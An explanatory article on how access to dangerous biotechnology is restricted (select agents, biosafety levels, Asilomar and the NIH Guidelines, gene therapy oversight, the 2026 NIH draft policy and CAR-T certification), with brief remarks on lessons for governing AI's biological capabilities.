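# Restricted access to dangerous biotechnology and its lessons for AI

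## Dangerous capabilities in biology and the ways access to them is limited

In biology, restricted access means that only approved institutions, people or projects may hold or use a particular capability, such as a pathogen, a type of experiment or a medical procedure. Most biological work is not restricted. Students in ordinary teaching laboratories grow *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium. The University of Michigan's *Teaching laboratory guidelines* (2023) gives a non-spore-forming type of it as an example of an organism unlikely to make a healthy adult ill. *Bacillus anthracis*, which belongs to the same genus, causes anthrax. A US laboratory may hold it only after registering with the government, and the FBI must assess each person before they work with it.

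*B. anthracis* is a select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on a US list whose possession, use and transfer the law regulates. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates 63 agents and toxins and had 230 registered institutions in 2024, according to its *About Us* page. It may also exempt a weakened strain of a listed pathogen, according to its *Select Agents and Toxins List*, so the rules can cover only some strains of a species.

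The US allows some work on anthrax because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need the bacterium. Biologists call something dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, and this applies to knowledge as well as organisms. In *Dual-Use Threats*, a survey of how governments control biological technology, Harris gives the example of Australian researchers who unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus while looking for a contraceptive to control wild mice. Their paper, published in February 2001, in effect showed readers how someone might construct a new and highly virulent pathogen.

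The mousepox work is also an example of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. Taken literally, the term covers much harmless genetics, such as engineering a bacterium to make insulin. The American Society for Microbiology calls the experiments that raise biosafety concerns "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research* in Becker's Hospital Review. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its guidance on laboratory biosecurity, uses the term only for work that could make a pathogen more harmful, so two people who disagree about gain-of-function research may have different experiments in mind. The US government uses a narrower term, dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, for the category it refuses to fund. An executive order used this term in May 2025, and a July 2026 policy now defines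 it.

Somatic gene therapy alters a patient's body cells, such as blood or liver cells, and is not intended to cause changes that the patient's children inherit. Human germline editing alters eggs, sperm or embryos, so descendants can inherit the result. Patients can weigh the risks of a somatic treatment and refuse it, but a person who grows from an edited embryo had no say in the edit and may pass a mistake on to their children.

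### Three dangers

Restrictions on biotechnology address three dangers. A treatment can harm the patient. A pathogen can accidentally infect a laboratory worker or escape from the building. Someone can deliberately use a pathogen, or knowledge about one, to hurt people.

Biosafety is protection against accidental exposure to biological agents or their unintended release. Biosecurity is protection against their theft, misuse or deliberate release, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) extends it to information as well as materials. (Farmers and ecologists use "biosecurity" differently, to mean keeping out pests and invasive species.) Neither term covers harm to patients, which drug regulators and ethics committees deal with.

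The term "biosecurity" is fairly new. Harris recounts that before 2001, officials saw biological threats mainly in terms of laboratory safety or state weapons programmes. In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to US media outlets and members of Congress, killing five people and injuring seventeen. Governments began to worry that terrorists might steal or divert a pathogen, and efforts to stop them became known as "biosecurity".

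Common microbes can cause harm by accident. The American Society for Microbiology issued *Guidelines for Biosafety in Teaching Laboratories* (Byrd, Maxwell and colleagues, 2019) because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had documented releases of *Salmonella* from teaching and clinical laboratories in 2011, 2014 and 2017. The guidelines warn that most microbes in a teaching laboratory can cause an infection in the right circumstances. They also warn that students can carry bacteria home on backpacks contaminated by a fine spray of culture.

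A control designed for one of these dangers may do little against another. A sealed suit protects a virologist from infection but does not stop them from stealing a vial. An FBI background check may keep a would-be attacker from getting access to stored pathogens, but it does not make needle accidents less likely among the scientists who pass. Training hospital staff to manage the side effects of a cell therapy makes patients safer but does not prevent the theft or accidental release of a pathogen.

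Many measures serve both safety and security. WHO describes the two as a spectrum, with protective equipment towards the safety end, staff reliability and information security towards the security end, and inventories, restricted entry and training in between. Occasionally the two aims conflict. Good safety practice, for example, is to post a sign on the laboratory door naming the pathogen inside, so that cleaners and firefighters know what to expect, but the sign also shows a thief where the pathogen is kept. In this case, the University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* advises balancing the two risks and, where no law requires a biosecurity programme, putting the health of staff and surroundings first.

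### Biosafety levels

The main defence against accidents is containment, which US laboratories grade in four biosafety levels (BSL). Each level adds to the precautions of the one below.

At BSL-1, people work on an open bench with microbes that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli*. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, and calls for self-closing doors that lock and equipment to decontaminate waste. BSL-3 is for microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Researchers there do their experiments inside ventilated cabinets, and the building draws air from the corridor into the laboratory to keep laboratory air from drifting out. BSL-4 is for agents such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses, which often kill and may have no vaccine or treatment. Workers either wear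 full-body suits with their own air supply or handle everything inside gas-tight cabinets.

Biosafety levels classify rooms and ways of working rather than microbes. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, an explanation from the US health department's preparedness office, bases the choice of precautions on a risk assessment of each experimental protocol. The same bacterium is more hazardous in a large volume, or in a procedure that throws droplets into the air. The risk also depends on who does the work. Byrd and colleagues accept only BSL-1 and BSL-2 work in teaching, pointing out that the official criteria assume trained staff, whereas teaching laboratories train people who are not yet competent.

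A biosafety level is also separate from legal permission to work with an agent. The levels reflect how easily a worker could become infected and how serious the infection would be, while the select agent list reflects a judgement about the threat to the public, animals and crops, so neither can replace the other. Tuberculosis bacteria, for example, call for BSL-3 precautions but are not select agents, while ricin is on the list even though it is a poison that cannot spread from one person to another.

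### Where a rule can take hold

A government or a profession can limit a dangerous capability by restricting institutions, people, experiments, materials or information.

Controlling institutions is the easiest approach to administer. A regulator can keep a register of laboratories, inspect them and shut them down. This approach assumes that dangerous work happens in registered places, an assumption that has become less reliable. Harris writes that the equipment of concern was once a short list of items, such as fermenters and aerosol test chambers, that relatively few countries had. Gene synthesis machines are now widely available, and some amateurs work outside any institution.

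Controls on people start with vetting. UNC says security depends first on the integrity and awareness of those who already have access. Because a check at hiring cannot guarantee that these will last, the university recommends periodic staff reviews and a way for colleagues to report concerns anonymously.

Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which review biological experiments for safety at research institutions, consider experiments one at a time. This allows finer judgements, because a reviewer can ask what a project is likely to produce, whatever organism it starts from. The weakness is that somebody has to foresee the result. The mousepox team did not foresee theirs, and it seems doubtful that a committee reading their proposal would have done better.

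Dangerous biological materials are hard to control. Inspectors can measure a stock of uranium by weighing it, but a count of vials is a poor guide to how much of a bacterial agent someone could have next month, because bacteria multiply. UNC concedes that exact quantities may be impractical to know. Most dangerous agents also occur in nature, in soil or in sick animals, where a skilled person could collect them without asking anyone. Still, controls on materials have spread well beyond the laboratory. By early 2016 the Australia Group, an informal body of 42 countries and the European Commission that coordinates export controls, had 90 human and animal microorganisms and 19 toxins on its lists. Synthesis screening, in which companies check orders for synthetic DNA or RNA and the customers who place them before shipping, extends control to genetic material that is not yet an organism.

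Information, including research methods, DNA sequence databases and design software, is the hardest to restrict because it spreads through conference talks and emails as well as journals, and nobody can recall it once it is out. Many journal editors check submissions for dual-use problems, but WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes the practice as voluntary and inconsistent, with no international standard for weighing a paper's risks against its benefits.

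Whoever writes the rule must also decide whether to name organisms or describe properties. A list of pathogens makes it clear what the rule covers. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues accept in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that lists remain useful for controlling whole organisms, for instance through export controls. But they object that biologists increasingly take parts from several organisms to confer a new trait, and a list cannot anticipate the result. A list may also make people less watchful about whatever is missing from it. A rule based on properties, such as a pathogen's ability to spread, avoids these problems but leaves more room for argument over what it covers. The U.S. government accepted that tradeoff in July 2026, describing its new definitions as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach.

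### What gives a rule its force

Criminal law applies to everyone, including people who never asked for permission, and breaking it can lead to prison. Licensing applies to people who want to carry out a regulated activity, and the authority that grants a licence can suspend or revoke it. The two are often combined, because a licensing requirement has little effect unless there is a penalty for acting without a licence.

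Funding conditions bind only those who accept the money. Under the US policy on dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, a university that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, while a laboratory with no federal funds is only strongly encouraged to comply. This leaves a large gap in the policy's formal coverage, but its practical importance depends on how much of the risky work is privately funded.

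Professional agreements, including the one behind the biosafety levels, have the least formal force. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, which sets out those levels, describes itself as an advisory document that is not intended as regulation, though it recognizes that some people use it that way. A funder or an employer can make such advice binding by writing it into a contract. Biosecurity outside the select agent system has also been voluntary. UNC knows of no federal requirement that a laboratory have a biosecurity programme, apart from the select agent regulations and two executive orders.

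The table sets out the main regimes. Several control access at more than one point. The select agent rules, for example, cover institutions, staff and materials.

| Regime | Gatekeeper | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules (US) | Federal Select Agent Program, with FBI checks on staff | Licence, with civil and criminal penalties |
| Biosafety levels (US) | The laboratory's own institution | Advisory, unless a funder or regulator adopts them |
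| Review of recombinant DNA research, which combines DNA from different sources (US) | Institutional biosafety committee | Funding condition |
| DGOF policy of July 2026 (US) | Federal funding agencies, with an independent review body | Funding condition |
| Gene and cell therapies | Drug regulator and, for some products, certified hospitals | Licence |
| Human embryo editing | National regulator or legislature | Criminal ban, licence or funding limit, depending on the country |
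| Synthesis screening | Companies that sell DNA and RNA | Began in 2009 as a voluntary agreement among suppliers |
| Publication of dual-use findings | Journal editors | Mostly voluntary |

A legally binding ban can go unenforced. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned biological weapons since 1975, has no system for verifying that its members comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its weapons programme, which by Harris's account employed some 65,000 people at its peak, many of them in facilities that passed for civilian research. Voluntary screening by a DNA supplier has far less legal force, but the supplier does check the order.

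AI developers and governments have turned to these regimes because AI models can increasingly help people plan and design biological work, and the same help could speed up the development of a vaccine or a weapon. Pannu and colleagues argue that evaluators can use biologists' long experience of sorting dangerous research from the harmless majority to decide which abilities to test for before a model's release, starting with those that could lead to a pandemic. The biological rules mostly don't cover software. The U.S. government left purely computational research outside its July 2026 prohibition, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Meanwhile, some AI companies have begun to decide for themselves which users may have access to a model's full biological abilities.

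## Committee review of recombinant DNA research and early gene therapy

Scientists began the first of these regimes themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species and putting it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. The next step was to put the result into *E. coli*, but Berg postponed the experiment. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and colleagues feared that an escaped strain might spread tumour genes. According to *Trust in Science*, an article on Asilomar and gene editing, researchers also worried about antibiotic resistance and bacterial toxins, and nobody could predict how the new combinations would behave.

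In April 1974 Berg gathered a small group at MIT to discuss what to do, and in July they published an open letter. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the letter called for a voluntary halt to experiments that gave bacteria a type of antibiotic resistance their species did not already have, and to experiments that joined animal virus genes to plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The signatories admitted that the danger was possible rather than demonstrated, and that the pause would delay some worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause.

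The pause was meant to last until an international meeting could assess the hazards. About 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Working groups had already drafted risk assessments for plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier, but that a few of the most dangerous experiments should not be done yet.

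### The Guidelines of 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed rules in June 1976. The NIH Guidelines combined two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, P1 to P4, similar to today's biosafety levels. Biological containment meant using a host bacterium too weak to survive outside the laboratory. It had three grades, and the middle one required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to maintain the inserted DNA under natural conditions.

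Researchers could use weaker containment of one kind if they used stronger containment of the other. Experiments with random fragments of primate DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with the middle grade of host or a P3 laboratory with the weakest host. DNA from frogs or fish required less of both kinds, because a virus hidden in primate DNA was thought more likely to infect people. The Guidelines also prohibited some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms.

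Nobody had measured most of these risks, so the first levels were largely informed guesses. Researchers then tested some of the risks. In the late 1970s a team working in a high-containment laboratory put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the Guidelines from 1978 onwards and eventually exempted most routine cloning. It could do this fairly easily because the Guidelines were conditions of NIH funding, so changing them did not require an act of Congress.

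### Local committees and a national one

Each institution with NIH support for recombinant research had to set up its own review committee, now called an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). Each committee needs at least five members, two of whom must have no other tie to the institution. It reads a proposal before the work starts, checks the laboratory and staff training, sets the containment level, and can refuse permission. Members may have useful local knowledge, such as that a ventilation system is unreliable or a team is careless. But most of them work for the same employer as the applicant, and an unusual proposal may be beyond their expertise.

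The national body was the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which NIH created in late 1974. It met in public and considered matters the rules did not yet cover, including new types of experiment and changes to the Guidelines. The RAC advised the NIH director, who made the decisions. In 1987, for instance, the RAC appointed a working group to review draft containment rules for plants and animals. The resulting document had to pass RAC review and then get the director's approval, according to the Federal Register (1994).

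The current Guidelines still divide approvals between the national and local levels. According to a summary by Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU, 2026), an experiment with genes for a toxin that kills vertebrates at less than 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight requires approval from both NIH and the IBC, while putting recombinant DNA into a human participant requires the IBC's approval.

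Neither body could observe work in the laboratory. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and started again with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it that September.

The rules covered private laboratories only in part, because they applied through the terms of NIH grants. An institution that took NIH money for recombinant research had to follow the Guidelines in all its recombinant work, whoever paid for it, or it could lose funding. A company without a grant did not have to follow them. This gap soon mattered, because in 1976 Herbert Boyer, one of the inventors of gene cloning and a signer of Berg's letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech.

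Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 and 1978 to set rules binding on every laboratory, but none passed. NIH instead invited companies to register committees and submit projects voluntarily. Many did, probably in part because a firm that ignored the recognized safety standard would have been in a weak position in court after an accident.

### Gene therapy from Cline to the first approved trial

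In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), treated two patients, one in Jerusalem and one in Naples, for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. He took bone marrow cells from each patient, exposed them to DNA containing a working gene and returned them to the body. UCLA's committee for the protection of human subjects had not approved the treatment, and it rejected his application that same month because it wanted more evidence from animals. Cline had used recombinant DNA after telling the hospital in Jerusalem that he would not. The treatments seem to have neither helped nor harmed the patients.

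An NIH inquiry concluded in 1981 that Cline had broken both the federal rules on human subjects and the Guidelines. He resigned as head of his division and lost some of his NIH grants. For three years he also needed NIH's approval before doing any work with patients or recombinant DNA, and NIH attached the inquiry's findings to his grant applications. These penalties were serious for a scientist who depended on federal grants, but they would have had little effect on one with private money. They also came after two people had already received the treatment.

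To prepare for the next proposal, an RAC working group that included scientists, ethicists and lawyers drew up the "Points to Consider", a long list of questions for investigators, in the mid-1980s. The questions covered the results of animal studies, how the investigators would choose patients and whether the new gene could reach eggs or sperm. The RAC announced that it would not consider proposals for germline editing.

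The first approved gene therapy trial began at NIH's own hospital in September 1990, after the RAC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had both agreed to it. The patient, four-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva, lacked the enzyme ADA, which severely weakened her immune system. W. French Anderson and his colleagues removed some of her white blood cells, used a disabled virus to add a working ADA gene, and infused the cells back. Her health improved, but she was still receiving injections of the enzyme, so it was hard to tell how much the gene had helped.

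### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

As trials multiplied, researchers complained that the RAC and the FDA were both reviewing the same protocols. In 1997 NIH took away the RAC's power to approve or reject trials and left that decision to the FDA. The RAC still discussed novel trials in public, and investigators still had to report serious adverse events to NIH.

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with diet and drugs. He volunteered for a University of Pennsylvania safety trial meant to lead to a treatment for babies with the severe form, so he could expect little benefit himself. On September 13, 1999, doctors infused a modified adenovirus carrying the missing gene into his liver. He had a massive immune reaction and died four days later.

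The FDA's investigators found that earlier participants had suffered liver damage serious enough that the team should have stopped and consulted the agency. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving high doses of a similar virus. Gelsinger's ammonia level just before the infusion was above the trial's limit. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital each paid a little over $500,000 to settle the government's allegations, without admitting wrongdoing. James Wilson, who had led the research institute, accepted restrictions that year on running clinical trials until 2010.

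After the death, NIH asked other researchers using adenoviruses for any overdue reports. They disclosed 691 serious adverse events, of which they had reported only 39, or about 6%, to NIH promptly as the rules required. Many participants were already gravely ill with cancer and other diseases, so gene therapy did not necessarily cause all of these events. Investigators had reported many of them to the FDA, which treats such reports as confidential. But the RAC, the only body that discussed these trials in public, had almost none of the data.

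The RAC had reviewed and approved the Pennsylvania trial in 1995, when it still had the power to approve trials. The failures that investigators found came later, in the conduct of the trial and in reporting. NIH responded by requiring any RAC review to finish before a trial enrolled patients and by bringing its reporting rules closer to the FDA's. To clarify who was responsible for each report, NIH also required investigators, from December 2001, to name in writing anyone they wanted to delegate reporting to before doing so.

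### Why the RAC stopped reviewing trials

In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advised the US government on health, recommended that the RAC review only exceptional trials, and NIH adopted this approach in 2016. NIH (2018) then proposed ending both RAC review of trials and the separate requirement to report to NIH. By then the FDA had approved its first gene therapies and had more than 700 active applications for trials. Francis Collins and Scott Gottlieb, who led NIH and the FDA, argued that the risks were no longer unusual enough to need their own system. The change took effect in April 2019, and NIH renamed the RAC and broadened its role to advising on emerging biotechnologies.

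The FDA kept its power to block a trial and continued to receive reports of serious side effects. Ethics boards remained responsible for informed consent, which IBCs had also been checking. NIH called the IBCs' checks duplicative and proposed that IBCs concentrate on biosafety, while still approving each gene transfer protocol. A hospital's IBC would therefore ask whether a patient could shed a modified virus and infect a nurse.

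This division of work removed much repetition, but it also ended routine public discussion of individual trials. The FDA has no real equivalent because it generally keeps trial applications secret to protect commercial information. The loss is probably small for familiar types of treatment but matters more for new ones, since outside scientists may hear about a problem only when the company or the investigators choose to publish.

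### The draft policy of August 2026

Nearly 50 years after the first version, the Guidelines still apply only to research that uses a particular technique. They do not cover a university laboratory's work with an unmodified pathogen, however dangerous, although many IBCs choose to review such work. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the Guidelines with a policy on biohazards in general.

Under the draft, which NIH published in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the rules would cover biomedical laboratory research that poses a known or potential risk to human health and involves any of the following:

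- unmodified microbes that cause human disease
- genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms, other than plants
- toxins, prions and other proteins that clump together and spread
- cells or organisms, other than plants, that contain any of these.

The draft sorts this work partly by risk group (RG), which ranks microbes from RG1 to RG4 by how severe a disease they cause, how easily they spread and whether a treatment exists. The investigator makes the first risk assessment, and the work then follows one of three routes to approval.

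| Who must approve | Examples |
|---|---|
| NIH and the IBC | Emerging, novel or animal-derived agents with no official risk group or containment recommendation; a first request to use lower containment for an RG3 or RG4 agent |
| The IBC | Other work with unmodified RG3 or RG4 agents; prions; toxins on the select agent list |
| One IBC member or a subgroup | Unmodified RG2 agents; genetically modified RG1 agents; well-characterized cell lines |

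NIH would thus concentrate on cases where nobody has yet settled the risk and on requests to relax precautions. Its definition of a novel agent includes organisms made by synthetic biology "in conjunction with artificial intelligence", so an IBC that received a proposal to build one would have to ask NIH for a containment level if no official recommendation existed. (A separate federal board, described in FASEB's *Washington Update*, deals with dangerous gain-of-function research.)

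The draft would be less strict about low-risk work than the current rules, which do not let a single member approve a project for the whole committee. It would also narrow the review of gene therapy again. IBCs must currently approve every trial that puts recombinant DNA into people. Under the draft, they would mainly review products that can replicate, shed from the body or insert themselves into a patient's DNA, and products that require riskier procedures (NIH, 2026).

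Like the Guidelines, the policy would apply throughout any institution that receives NIH money, including to biomedical research that NIH does not fund. Because it would cover a much wider range of research than the Guidelines, a foundation-funded group that grows unmodified tuberculosis bacteria at an NIH-funded university would come under federal rules of this kind for the first time. A company with no NIH money would still be outside the rules, and NIH asked commenters how it might encourage such organizations to comply voluntarily.

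An institution would need a written assurance, approved by NIH for up to four years, before doing any covered research. NIH could restrict or withdraw its approval, which would make the system more like licensing than the current registration of committees.

Institutions currently have 30 days to report most significant problems, although NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* requires immediate notice of certain exposures. The draft would also require notice within 24 hours of any suspected laboratory infection, any release that could threaten the community and any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, followed by a full report within 30 days. Institutions would have to post incident reports online, including those too minor to send to NIH.

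Such publicity lets neighbours and other laboratories learn from accidents, but it also gives an institution a reason to define "incident" narrowly. The draft tries to offset this with a national data centre that would accept confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use those reports for enforcement unless the incident had led to an infection or an environmental release. It is hard to predict whether staff would trust that promise.

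People NIH consulted before the draft disagreed about who should have authority. Representatives of the campaign group Biosafety Now asked for a policy that applied to everyone and had the force of law, according to NIH's meeting summary (NIH, 2026). They also wanted IBCs to have resources similar to those of other institutional bodies. At a meeting with the American Society for Microbiology, one suggestion was to replace NIH approval for certain experiments with more autonomy for local biosafety officers (NIH, 2026). The draft gives each side some of what it asked for, but it remains a condition of funding, and Biosafety Now's main request would need legislation.

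Comments closed on October 19, 2026. NIH (2026) scheduled the final policy for that autumn but does not appear to have published it by early December, so the existing Guidelines remain in force. Institutions would have six months after publication before the new rules took effect.

### Whether Asilomar shows that self-regulation works

Scientists often cite Asilomar as proof that researchers can govern a dangerous technology themselves, and the claim has some merit. Berg and his colleagues warned of the risks before any known accident, although this set back some of their own work, and their competitors stopped too. A legislature would probably have taken much longer and might have written rules that were harder to relax once the evidence improved.

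The voluntary pause lasted only about seven months, covered two kinds of experiment and involved a fairly small number of laboratories, whose members mostly knew each other and expected to resume work soon. From 1976, NIH backed the rules with its control of grants. Cline knew the professional norms and went ahead anyway, which suggests why this backing was necessary. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the recombinant DNA work of the 1970s, but this is weak evidence that the system worked, because tests in that decade suggested that the original hazard was smaller than scientists had feared.

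A second objection is that the organizers concentrated on accidents and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings. The Soviet Union was then expanding its secret biological weapons programme, which containment rules could not restrain. Scientists and the press were also already discussing the ethics of altering humans. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes a 1971 summer school in Sicily where about eighty people argued until midnight about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. The organizers' defence is that they had less than four days, and a meeting that also tried to settle weapons policy and the ethics of altering humans might have agreed on nothing.

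That defence is reasonable for the agenda but less convincing as a reason for leaving out the public. Lawyers and journalists attended Asilomar, but laboratory technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no real part in the decision. Some of those neighbours soon demanded a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of non-specialist residents to study it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH Guidelines with some extra precautions. The council made these rules law in 1977 and, unlike NIH, applied them to private laboratories as well. Companies still came to the city, including Biogen, one of the first biotechnology firms, which opened a laboratory there a few years later.

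## Gene and cell therapies given only at certified hospitals

The FDA, which took over decisions about gene therapy trials from the RAC, can approve a treatment for sale and still limit which hospitals may give it. Normally, any US doctor can prescribe a drug once the FDA has approved it. But since 2007, Congress has let the agency require a manufacturer to run a safety programme, called a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), in order to sell a drug with serious risks. The stricter programmes limit supply to certified hospitals, doctors or pharmacies.

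From 2017 to 2025 the FDA used a safety program called a REMS to control CAR-T therapy, in which a company genetically alters a patient's immune cells so that they attack cancer. The rules protected patients from side effects and did not address weapons. One person's altered immune cells cannot start an epidemic, and the FDA was concerned with whether hospitals could handle medical emergencies rather than whether they could prevent theft.

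### The side effects

Kymriah, made by Novartis, was the first CAR-T product on the US market. A hospital collects a patient's T cells, a type of white blood cell, and ships them to a Novartis factory. There a modified virus inserts the gene for a chimeric antigen receptor (CAR), a protein that directs the T cells to a marker called CD19 on leukaemia cells. Novartis multiplies the cells, freezes them and returns them to the hospital, which infuses them into the same patient.

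The FDA approved Kymriah in August 2017 for children and young adults with a form of acute leukaemia that had resisted treatment or relapsed at least twice. The FDA's *Summary Basis for Regulatory Action* (Lu, 2017) reported remission within three months in 52 of 63 patients. But 54 of the 68 patients in the safety analysis developed cytokine release syndrome, in which the activated immune system releases large amounts of signalling proteins. The syndrome can resemble flu or, in severe cases, cause organ failure. Thirty-three cases were severe, and FDA reviewers attributed two deaths to the syndrome. Forty-four patients also had neurological problems such as confusion, seizures or difficulty speaking, though these usually passed.

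Doctors can treat the syndrome with the drug tocilizumab, and half of the patients who developed the syndrome needed one to three doses. The main worry was that a patient would fall ill in a hospital that did not recognize the problem or have the drug. During the trial, Novartis used only transplant centres and trained their staff on site. The reviewers credited these precautions with reducing harm and carried them into the REMS. The trial had no comparison group of less prepared hospitals, so nobody knows how much difference the precautions made.

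### What certification involved

Before a hospital could give Kymriah, its staff had to attend live training and pass a test. The hospital had to keep at least two doses of tocilizumab on site for each patient and report every case of cytokine release syndrome or neurological toxicity. During a tocilizumab shortage in the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA accepted one dose, according to Pink Sheet's *Tocilizumab Shortage Prompts US FDA To Loosen CAR-T REMS Requirements*. Novartis ran the certification and audited the hospitals.

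The FDA in turn supervised Novartis. In its approval letter, the FDA (2017) asked for annual reports on the number of patients at each hospital, the audit findings, and the test questions that staff most often got wrong. Novartis also had to name any uncertified hospital that had treated a patient and describe what it had done to prevent a repeat.

A manufacturer is well placed to restrict a therapy to certified hospitals. Novartis made each dose for one patient and tracked it from cell collection to infusion, so it could refuse to ship a dose to an uncertified hospital. A supplier of bacteria has much less control because its customers can grow more.

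Hospitals had to duplicate work because each manufacturer enforced the rules for its own products in its own way. A hospital that wanted to offer all six early CAR-T products had to satisfy several companies. *Awakening from REMS*, by Locke, Mahmoudjafari and colleagues, describes the training, testing and audits as time-consuming and often redundant. Frederick Locke, a cancer specialist in Florida, said in Targeted Oncology's *Behind the FDA's Elimination of REMS Program for CAR T-Cell Therapies* (2025) that this burden led some centres not to offer every approved product, and that smaller hospitals without a transplant programme had found it hard to start offering the therapies.

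### Distance and access

Patients had to stay within two hours of the treatment centre for four weeks and avoid driving for eight. The American Society of Hematology's *FDA-Mandated CAR-T Monitoring Period Could be Halved* (2024) attributes these limits to the REMS, while Locke says they were in the product labels. Most centres wanted patients to stay within 30 to 60 minutes' travel and have a dedicated caregiver. Lodging, monitoring and other non-drug costs could add between $30,000 and $56,000 to a treatment that often cost more than $500,000, according to *Eliminating REMS for CAR T-Cell Therapies* (Orosco-Ttamina, Arana Yi and colleagues, 2025).

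Ahmed, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Antigen Receptor T-Cell Access in Patients with Relapsed/Refractory Large B-Cell Lymphoma*, examined insurance claims for 5,011 patients with this fast-growing blood cancer, 628 of whom received CAR-T. People who lived two to four hours' drive from a centre had about a third lower odds of receiving it than people within half an hour. Beyond four hours the difference was not statistically significant, which would be surprising if distance were the only obstacle. The gaps by income and race were larger. Patients in the lowest income group had less than half the odds of those in the highest, and Black patients had less than half the odds of White patients.

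A study of Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, found even lower use. Only 122 of 2,241 patients (5.4%) on their third or later line of treatment between 2017 and 2020 received CAR-T, according to a co-author's post, Healthcare Economist's *Inequalities in CAR T-Cell Therapy Access for US Patients with Relapsed/Refractory DLBCL* (2025). In states with poor access, the nearest centre was 104 miles away on average. The researchers estimated that cutting this distance to 34 miles, the average in states with better access, would raise the number of patients treated by about 38%.

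By 2025 the three lymphoma products had 169 authorized centres, but Ricci, Duffy and colleagues calculated in *Mapping Access Deserts* that 30% of people in the contiguous US still lived more than an hour's drive from one.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the REMS. Specialist hospitals cluster in cities and would probably have given most of the treatment even without a certification rule. Access also depends on referral. In Spain in 2020, doctors requested CAR-T for only 200 of an estimated 294 medically eligible lymphoma patients, according to *Comparative analysis of CAR T-cell therapy access for DLBCL patients*. Locke thinks only 20% or 30% of the Americans who could benefit receive it, and blames missed referrals as well as travel.

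### How the FDA loosened the rules

In December 2022 Locke and colleagues from the American Society for Transplantation and Cellular Therapy (ASTCT) told the FDA that the programmes duplicated work hospitals already did. The society held a workshop in June 2023 for about 70 clinicians, regulators, manufacturers and accreditors. They broadly agreed that hospitals and professional societies could take over the training, a central database could collect the safety data, and accrediting bodies could check the centres.

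In June 2024, the FDA notice *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (2024) dropped the training requirements and the extra reporting but kept certification and the tocilizumab rule. That November, the agency approved a seventh product, Aucatzyl, without a REMS. On June 26, 2025, the FDA (2025) ended the programmes for the other six and shortened the restrictions in their labels.

| Requirement | At launch | From June 2024 | From June 2025 |
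|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital certification | Yes | Yes | No |
| REMS training | Yes | No | No |
| Tocilizumab on site | Two doses per patient | Two doses per patient | No REMS rule |
| Side-effect reports | REMS and routine channels | Routine channels | Routine channels |
| Staying near care | Four weeks | Four weeks | Two weeks |
| No driving | Eight weeks | Eight weeks | Two weeks |
| Long-term cancer study | 15 years | 15 years | 15 years |

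The new labels ask patients to stay near "a healthcare facility", which gives them more choice about where to spend the two weeks.

The agency's reasons were that doctors now had established guidelines and long experience with the side effects, and that reports of those side effects had remained stable. It did not cite a comparison between certified and uncertified hospitals, which would have been hard to make because uncertified hospitals were not supposed to have the product.

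Better evidence supported the shorter monitoring period. Nausheen Ahmed and her colleagues reviewed 475 lymphoma patients at nine centres. About 60% developed cytokine release syndrome, but no new case began more than 12 days after infusion, and new neurological cases after two weeks were very rare. However, Orosco-Ttamina and colleagues note that Kymriah's label records one case of the syndrome starting on day 51, so the shorter period leaves a small risk that a patient will fall ill far from a specialist.

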